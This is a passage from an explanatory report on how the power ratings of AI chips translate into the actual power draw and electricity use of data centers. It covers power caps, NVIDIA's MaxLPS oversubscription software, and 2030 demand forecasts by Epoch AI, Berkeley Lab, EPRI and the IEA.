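The 76% figure for H100 nodes may be too low for newer racks, because GPUs make up 75% of the GB300 rack's rating, compared with 55% of the H100 node's. If the GPUs run near their limit, the rack should use a larger share of its rated power than the H100 node does.

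All of this evidence comes from a few machines. Latif and colleagues and Luo and colleagues each tested one server, and Zand and colleagues' power figures come from one B200 and one B300. The GPUs' built-in sensors can be off by about 5%. Commercial developers train on tens of thousands of GPUs and seldom publish their power data. They also have more reason than a university to tune their software to keep expensive chips busy, so their GPUs may well draw more power.

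Data on newer chips are especially scarce. *The 1/W Law* (2026), a paper on inference efficiency, puts an H100's power draw under load at 86% of its TDP. As of March 2026, no one had published curves showing how the B200's power draw rises with the number of requests, so the paper applies the H100's percentage to the B200, with an uncertainty of 20% either way.

### Power caps and oversubscription

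Data centers have a fixed supply of power, and an operator who reserves each server's full rating leaves some of that supply unused. Brookhaven puts five H100 nodes in each rack and reserves 10.2 kW per node, or 51 kW in all, plus a safety margin. Six nodes running at the highest power Latif and colleagues measured would also need 51 kW.

Oversubscription means installing more servers than the supply could power if they all ran at their maximum. It works as long as the servers don't all peak together. If they do, the operator needs a way to cut power quickly, usually by capping each chip's power below its TDP.

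*Characterizing Power Management Opportunities for LLMs in the Cloud* (Patel, Choukse and colleagues, 2024) examined production clusters running large language models. Training clusters left only about 3% of their power unused at peak, while inference clusters left about 21%. In training, all the GPUs work on the same model and reach their heaviest steps together. Newkirk and colleagues estimated that the power draw of an 80,000-chip cluster could swing by 24 MW within 20 milliseconds. Fine-tuning on eight A100s often peaked above the allocated power, according to slides for the paper by Patel, Choukse and colleagues.

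Inference servers handle separate requests, each in two phases. The model first processes the whole prompt in parallel, which takes a lot of computation and power. It then generates the answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, which takes less power because the chip is mostly waiting for data from memory. At any moment some servers are processing prompts while others are generating answers, so their power peaks largely average out across the cluster.

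Patel and colleagues simulated a control system that fits 30% more servers into an inference cluster with little loss of performance. If the original servers' demand peaks at 79% of the cluster's power supply, 27% more servers would fit without any power caps. With 30% more, demand would peak at about 103% of the supply, so the system would occasionally have to slow some servers.

The backup power equipment needs demand to fall within 10 seconds of an overload, but a remote command to cap the GPUs' power could take 40 seconds. An emergency brake worked in five seconds by bringing the GPUs almost to a halt. Software inside the server could set a cap in milliseconds, but on rented machines the customer controls that software. *Phase-Decoupled, Model-Calibrated Power Control for Disaggregated LLM Serving* (2026) suggests that the B200 can be capped in far less than 40 seconds, but its method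 also relies on control from inside the server.

The effect of a power cap depends on the job. On Luo and colleagues' server, a model solving math problems one at a time generated about 48 tokens a second at any cap from 400 to 600 W per GPU. Memory limited its speed in this range, so a slower clock made no difference. At 300 W, it ran at a third of that speed, and the server used 2.5 times as much energy per token as at 400 W. When the same server handled four new requests a second, 300 W was the most efficient setting. Operators have to test each model and chip to find the right cap.

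### NVIDIA's 100 MW design

NVIDIA sells a version of oversubscription called MaxLPS. Its software monitors the GPUs and racks and moves unused power to those that need it, within a fixed limit for the site. In NVIDIA's inference tests, MaxLPS cut the power reserved for a GB200 rack from 125 to 90 kW without reducing its output. For a Vera Rubin rack, it cut the reserved power from 136 to 101 kW, which is 44% of the rack's 227 kW TDP. Most of the reduction from the TDP did not come from MaxLPS, because the reserved power was already 91 kW below the TDP without it.

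NVIDIA projects that the MaxLPS software and careful site planning will let operators fit up to 40% more Rubin GPUs into the same power budget. MaxLPS is still a developer preview, and NVIDIA advises against using it in production outside authorized collaborations.

NVIDIA's estimates of wasted power need careful interpretation. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), NVIDIA's Boyle said that a data center with a gigawatt of provisioned power probably uses only 600 MW. NVIDIA's example budget for a 100 MW site also leaves 60 MW for AI work, but 30 MW of the other 40 MW goes to rack losses and to facility overhead such as cooling. The site needs that power, so software can't simply redirect it to more GPUs.

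NVIDIA's specifications for Vera Rubin include a 100 MW site with 40,000 GPUs, or 2.5 kW per GPU for all equipment, including CPUs, networking and cooling. The GPU alone has a reported maximum of 2.3 kW, and a rack at its full TDP needs 3.15 kW per GPU. The site's 556 racks would draw 126 MW at full TDP before any cooling, and would still need about 106 MW at the lower MaxQ setting.

A footnote explains that the design assumes MaxLPS. The design is feasible if the GPUs mostly run inference. At the 101 kW per rack from NVIDIA's test, 556 racks draw 56 MW, which fits within the 60 MW in its example budget. Training needs more power, and NVIDIA accepts that a site that does a lot of training may have to start with fewer racks. Without the full 40% gain from MaxLPS, the same site would hold about 28,600 GPUs, with 3.5 kW for each. That is enough power to run every rack at its TDP, with about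 10% of the site's power left over.

NVIDIA also lists the site's inference speed as 2 zettaflops, or 2 × 10²¹ operations per second. This is the peak speed of one GPU multiplied by 40,000, and another footnote shows that it includes the gain from sparsity. In *Nvidia touts benefits of its DSX MaxLPS site power management approach*, Tom's Hardware judged the figure to be an estimate and expected real jobs to run much slower. One reason to agree is that the site's power budget is too small to run all 40,000 GPUs at maximum power at once.

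## From chip ratings to electricity forecasts (2025 and 2026)

Forecasts of AI's power needs use two quantities. Power capacity, in watts, is the most a facility can draw at one time. Electricity use, in watt-hours, is the energy it draws over a period. A 100 MW site that ran at its limit for all 8,760 hours of a year would use 0.88 TWh, but most sites use much less. Power companies plan lines and generators around capacity, while fuel, emissions and bills depend mostly on energy.

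### Counting chips to get gigawatts

Epoch AI estimated that all the AI chips sold by the end of 2025 would need about 30 GW, roughly what New York State draws at its peak. It counted the chips that NVIDIA, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei had sold since 2022, multiplied the number of each chip by its TDP, and multiplied the total by 2.5 to cover everything else in a data center. The chips alone therefore account for about 12 GW.

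The 2.5 is a rounded version of a product that Epoch AI derived mostly from NVIDIA's GB200 systems:

1.53 (rest of the server) × 1.14 (other computing equipment) × 1.4 (cooling and electrical losses) = 2.44

The first factor matches the GB200 rack, where GPUs account for 86 kW of the 132 kW total. The second covers switches between servers and the machines that manage the cluster. The third is peak PUE, the site's total power divided by that of its computing equipment when everything runs at full load. Epoch AI averaged the Uptime Institute's value of 1.44 for data centers above 30 MW and SemiAnalysis's value of 1.35 for AI data centers. With these factors, the GPUs take about 41% of a site's peak power, and cooling and electrical losses take 29%.

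Other chips need different multipliers. For an H100 server, the first factor is 1.82 (10.2 kW ÷ 5.6 kW) and the product is 2.9. For a GB300 rack, the product is 2.1 because the GPUs take a larger share of the power. Using 2.5 for every chip gives estimates that are too low for older chips and too high for the newest ones, though these errors partly cancel in a total that includes both.

Epoch AI acknowledges that the chips would need 30 GW only if all of them ran at full load at once. The figure also includes some extrapolated sales for late 2025, and probably some chips whose data centers were not yet finished.

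### From rated power to electricity use

A model from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory (Berkeley Lab), a US government laboratory in California, also starts from ratings but estimates electricity use. Smith, Hubbard and colleagues (2026), in *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report*, add each year's server shipments to the servers already running and retire AI servers with accelerators after five years. They give each type of server a rated power, which is roughly the sum of its parts' TDPs, and convert it to an average over the year:

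average power = working power × utilization + idle power × (1 − utilization)

Multiplying by the number of servers, the hours in a year and the PUE gives the electricity use.

Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's *2024 United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (2025) sets working power at 70% of the rating. The lab had once assumed 100%, and its researchers told Data Center Knowledge in 2024 that they were considering 80%. They chose 70% after measurements of H100 nodes in training averaged 74%, going slightly lower because some jobs don't keep the hardware fully busy. They also tried values from 60% to 80% in that report. The 2026 update drops that range because they consider the measurements reliable, although newer racks may well use a larger share of their rating than H100 nodes do.

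Utilization is the average computing load on a server over a year, as a share of its maximum. Smith and colleagues assume 80% for training and, by 2030, 20% for inference, half the inference figure in the earlier report. Operators have to install enough inference servers for the busiest hours, so much of that equipment is lightly used for the rest of the day. Smith and colleagues based both assumptions on conversations with industry experts and found almost no data to check them against.

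| Share of rated power, except utilization | Training | Inference in 2030 | Inference in 2030, high case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working power | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| Idle power | 20% | 20% | 30% |
| Utilization | 80% | 20% | 30% |
| Resulting average power | 60% | 30% | 42% |

In the standard inference case, average power is 30% of the rating, and idling accounts for 16 of those 30 percentage points. The average therefore depends heavily on the assumed idle power, originally 20% of the rating. An architect at a large chip company confirmed that figure but couldn't say whether it holds once customers manage the machines themselves. Some experts told Berkeley Lab that idle power could reach 50% of the rating where operators keep servers ready to respond instantly, which would raise average inference power to 54%.

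The formula may also underestimate the power drawn by lightly loaded servers, because it assumes that power rises in a straight line with load, from idle to working power. Vercellino and colleagues measured a curve for H100 inference that levels off. On a curve like that, a server at 20% load draws more power than it would on a straight line.

### A million GPUs, step by step

Suppose a company installs one million GB200 GPUs at 1.2 kW each. Epoch AI's factors give a power capacity of 1.2 GW × 2.44, or 2.9 GW. If the site drew that much all year, it would use about 26 TWh.

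Berkeley Lab's assumptions give a much lower figure. Its PUE for AI sites is also lower, at about 1.14, because it is an annual average and covers mostly efficient, liquid-cooled buildings.

| Step | Training | Inference in 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| GPUs: 1 million × 1.2 kW | 1.20 GW | 1.20 GW |
| Whole servers: × 1.53 | 1.84 GW | 1.84 GW |
| All computing equipment: × 1.14 | 2.09 GW | 2.09 GW |
| Average over the year: × 60% or 30% | 1.26 GW | 0.63 GW |
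| With cooling and losses: × 1.14 | 1.43 GW | 0.72 GW |
| Electricity use: × 8,760 hours | 12.5 TWh | 6.3 TWh |

The same GPUs use about half of the flat-out figure in training and a quarter of it in inference. (The table applies the servers' percentages to the network switches too, which probably makes both results slightly low.)

The same conversion turns Epoch AI's 30 GW into 64 to 128 TWh a year, depending on the mix of work, compared with 263 TWh if every chip ran at full power all year. The lower range is easier to believe. *Scaling Intelligence* (2025), a forecast that the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI) produced with Epoch AI, reports that RAND, a research organization, and the International Energy Agency (IEA) both estimated AI's share of the world's data-center electricity in 2024 at about 15%. Data centers used 415 TWh in total that year, which puts AI's share at about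 62 TWh.

### Berkeley Lab's results for 2030

Smith and colleagues estimate that US data centers of all kinds used 192 TWh in 2024. In their reference case, that rises to 649 TWh in 2030, or 11.8% of the country's electricity. AI servers account for 55% of the 649 TWh, not counting their share of the cooling.

| Scenario | What changes | US data centers in 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Reference case | | 649 TWh |
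| Fewer accelerators | 15% fewer GPUs and custom chips | 578 TWh |
| More custom chips | 15% more custom chips | 664 TWh |
| Shorter lifetime | accelerated servers last 4 years, not 5 | 590 TWh |
| High inference energy | idle power and inference utilization at 30% | 782 TWh |
| All low values together | | 521 TWh |
| All high values together | | 843 TWh |

The high-inference case makes the largest difference, without adding chips or changing their ratings. Smith and colleagues expect training to take about 20% of AI server power by 2030, down from 35% in 2024. With that mix, the average AI server draws about 36% of its rated power in the reference case and 46% in the high case. Better data on how busy inference servers are, and how much power they draw when idle, would improve this forecast more than greater precision in any chip's TDP.

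Smith and colleagues also convert the reference case into grid connection capacity. Spread over a year, 649 TWh is an average of 74 GW. Data centers use about half of their connection capacity on average, because they keep spare capacity for failures and maintenance, so they would need 148 GW of connections. The 50% figure is poorly documented, and at 60% they would need about 123 GW. The high-inference case needs the same 148 GW, since the installed equipment is the same but is used more heavily.

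These connections could not supply every server's full rating. The AI servers' 357 TWh is an average of 41 GW over a year. If that is 36% of their rated power, the servers are rated at about 113 GW in total. Adding other equipment and peak cooling with Epoch AI's factors brings this to about 180 GW, more than Berkeley Lab's total for all US data centers. Either operators will have to plan around actual power draw, as in NVIDIA's 100 MW design, or the two sets of assumptions are inconsistent.

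### Counting chips that don't exist yet

A forecast for 2030 has to cover chips that nobody has finished designing. Berkeley Lab gets its shipment forecasts from the market research firm International Data Corporation (IDC). IDC's analysts count future high-end GPUs as "B300-equivalents", based on the number and size of their dies. They expect the supply of dies to limit the market, regardless of how many dies each package holds.

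If factories can make two million large dies, NVIDIA can build one million B300s with two dies each, which at 1.4 kW per B300 add up to 1.4 GW. If it instead builds packages with four of these dies, rated at 2.8 kW, it can make only 500,000, and the total is still 1.4 GW. A forecaster who applied the 2.8 kW rating to one million packages would count every die twice and get 2.8 GW.

The method assumes that power scales with die size. That was about right from the H100 to the B300, but Rubin's rating per die is much higher. One Rubin GPU counts as one B300-equivalent, or 1,400 W, because it also has two large dies, but it may draw 2,300 W. Smith and colleagues knew of Rubin's specifications but did not use them, adding only a little power after 2026 for larger memories.

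The error could be large. A Rubin rack's power rating is 68% higher than a GB300 rack's, or about 41% higher at its lower power setting. If half of the AI servers' 357 TWh in 2030 goes to GPUs with Rubin's power per die, the higher ratings would add roughly 73 to 121 TWh before cooling, about as much as the high-inference case adds. Operators may run Rubin chips well below their maximum power, and a shortage of grid connections could keep some chips out of service. Even so, the reference case is probably too low on this point unless shipments fall short.

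They may fall short, because IDC has cut its forecasts of 2030 accelerator shipments by as much as half. IDC raised its revenue forecasts over the same period, which suggests buyers are moving to fewer, more expensive and more powerful packages. The change in how IDC counts accelerators may also explain part of the cut.

The ratings of custom chips are a smaller problem. Smith and colleagues use published specifications for NVIDIA's servers, but for AMD's, Google's and Amazon's they rely on estimates by Omdia, another market research firm. Custom chips such as the TPU and Trainium made up 27% of the accelerators shipped in 2024. In the scenarios, increasing their number by 15% adds 15 TWh, so together they probably account for about 100 TWh in 2030. If Omdia's wattages were wrong by 20%, the national total would change by about 3%.

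The number of these chips in the United States is just as uncertain. IDC gives only a worldwide figure, and Berkeley Lab assigns all of it to the United States, even though Google also runs TPUs in the Netherlands and Taiwan.

### More chips, and more watts per chip

*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) uses data on about 500 large AI systems. From 2019 to 2025, the power needs of the leading systems grew by a factor of 2.0 a year, and the number of chips in them by a factor of 1.6. Power per chip therefore grew by a factor of about 1.25 a year (2.0 ÷ 1.6), including each chip's share of the power used by servers, network and cooling.

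The growth rates multiply, so the fair way to divide the total growth between them is by doublings. A factor of 1.6 is 0.68 of a doubling, and a factor of 1.25 is 0.32. About two-thirds of the growth therefore came from using more chips and one-third from more power per chip.

The largest machines at each end of the period show a similar split between growth in chip count and growth in power per chip. Summit, a US government supercomputer, had 27,648 V100s and needed 13 MW in 2019, or 470 W per chip. In March 2025 Colossus, built by Elon Musk's xAI, had 200,000 H100s and H200s and needed about 300 MW, or 1,500 W per chip. Total power rose 23-fold, with seven times as many chips and three times the power per chip. The TDP rose only 2.3-fold, so the rest of the increase per chip came from other equipment or from differences in how the two totals were calculated.

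The split is approximate. Pilz and colleagues give a 90% confidence interval of 1.6 to 2.2 for the factor by which power grew each year, and their data cover just 10–20% of the world's AI supercomputing capacity. Smaller sites may have followed a different trend.

If the trends continue, the leading system in June 2030 will have two million chips and need 9 GW, or 4.5 kW per chip. That figure is plausible because, by Epoch AI's factors, a 2.3 kW Rubin GPU already needs about 5 kW when its share of the rack, the network and peak cooling is included.

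### Forecasts that start from computation

EPRI's forecast for the largest training runs takes a different route. It starts from the amount of computation used to train leading models, which has grown by a factor of 4.2 a year since 2018:

growth in power = growth in computation ÷ (growth in efficiency × growth in training time)

EPRI assumes that each year chips will do 33–52% more operations per watt and training runs will last 10–20% longer. If computation grows by a factor of 4.2 a year, power demand grows by a factor of 4.2 ÷ (1.33 × 1.10), or 2.9, at the low ends of those ranges and 4.2 ÷ (1.52 × 1.20), or 2.3, at the high ends. After allowing for uncertainty in the growth of computation, EPRI estimates a factor of 2.2 to 2.9 a year. The largest run would grow from about 100 MW in early 2025 to 1 to 2 GW by 2028 and 4 to 16 GW by 2030.

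Most of this range is above the past growth rate of 2.2 times a year, because EPRI expects training times to grow more slowly. Until recently, training times grew by 25–50% a year, which spread the work over more days and reduced the power needed at once. Many runs now take around 100 days, and a developer who waits too long risks falling behind competitors with newer chips and methods. EPRI acknowledges that slower growth in training time could also slow the growth in computation, and it considers the top of its range less likely.

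Chip ratings affect this forecast only indirectly. EPRI estimates today's power from the peak capacity of the servers and data centers that trained recent models, and its efficiency figures divide a chip's peak speed by its TDP. A higher TDP doesn't change the forecast if speed rises in proportion, because the developer then needs fewer chips. If TDP rises faster than speed, the forecast rises. The 52% figure assumes a switch from 16-bit to 8-bit arithmetic, and Rubin's efficiency gains are nearly all in such low-precision formats.

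EPRI also expected AI data centers in the United States to need more than 50 GW by 2030. Eleven months later, in the Epoch AI overview *What you need to know about AI energy use*, Ostrovsky (2026) put the figure at up to 100 GW if the trend continues, with a single training run needing 10 GW. EPRI had assumed that AI's worldwide capacity was 10 GW in 2025, a third of Epoch AI's later count for the end of that year. Growth during the year explains some of the gap, but 10 GW would have grown to only about 16 GW at the 64% annual rate that EPRI took from the trend in installed chips.

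### The IEA's world total

In November 2026 the IEA projected that data centers worldwide would use about 1,000 TWh in 2030 (Kitson, *CO₂ emissions from data centres will rise by 70% by 2030*, 2026). This figure covers every kind of data center and measures energy rather than power, so comparing it with EPRI's figures in gigawatts requires further assumptions. The projection is close to the one the IEA made in April, when it expected demand to double by 2030 and AI's part of it to triple (w.media, *Data center power demand will double by 2030*, 2026).

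The IEA's number probably depends partly on chip ratings too. PV Tech's *AI data centre demand to ‘more than double’ by 2030* reports that the agency called near-term server shipments a "key input" to an earlier projection, and Smith and colleagues describe its 2025 method as broadly consistent with their own. A forecaster who starts from shipments needs a wattage for each server, and usually begins with the rating. The IEA may have changed its method for the November edition.

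The IEA and Berkeley Lab disagree about the size of the increase. The IEA has estimated that the United States accounts for 45% of the world's data-center electricity. If that share held in 2030, a world total of 1,000 TWh would mean about 450 TWh for the United States, below even Berkeley Lab's low case of 521 TWh. The IEA's 2025 projection for the United States was similar, at about 430 TWh. Smith and colleagues attribute the gap between that figure and their own mainly to different assumptions about how many servers and accelerators companies will buy.
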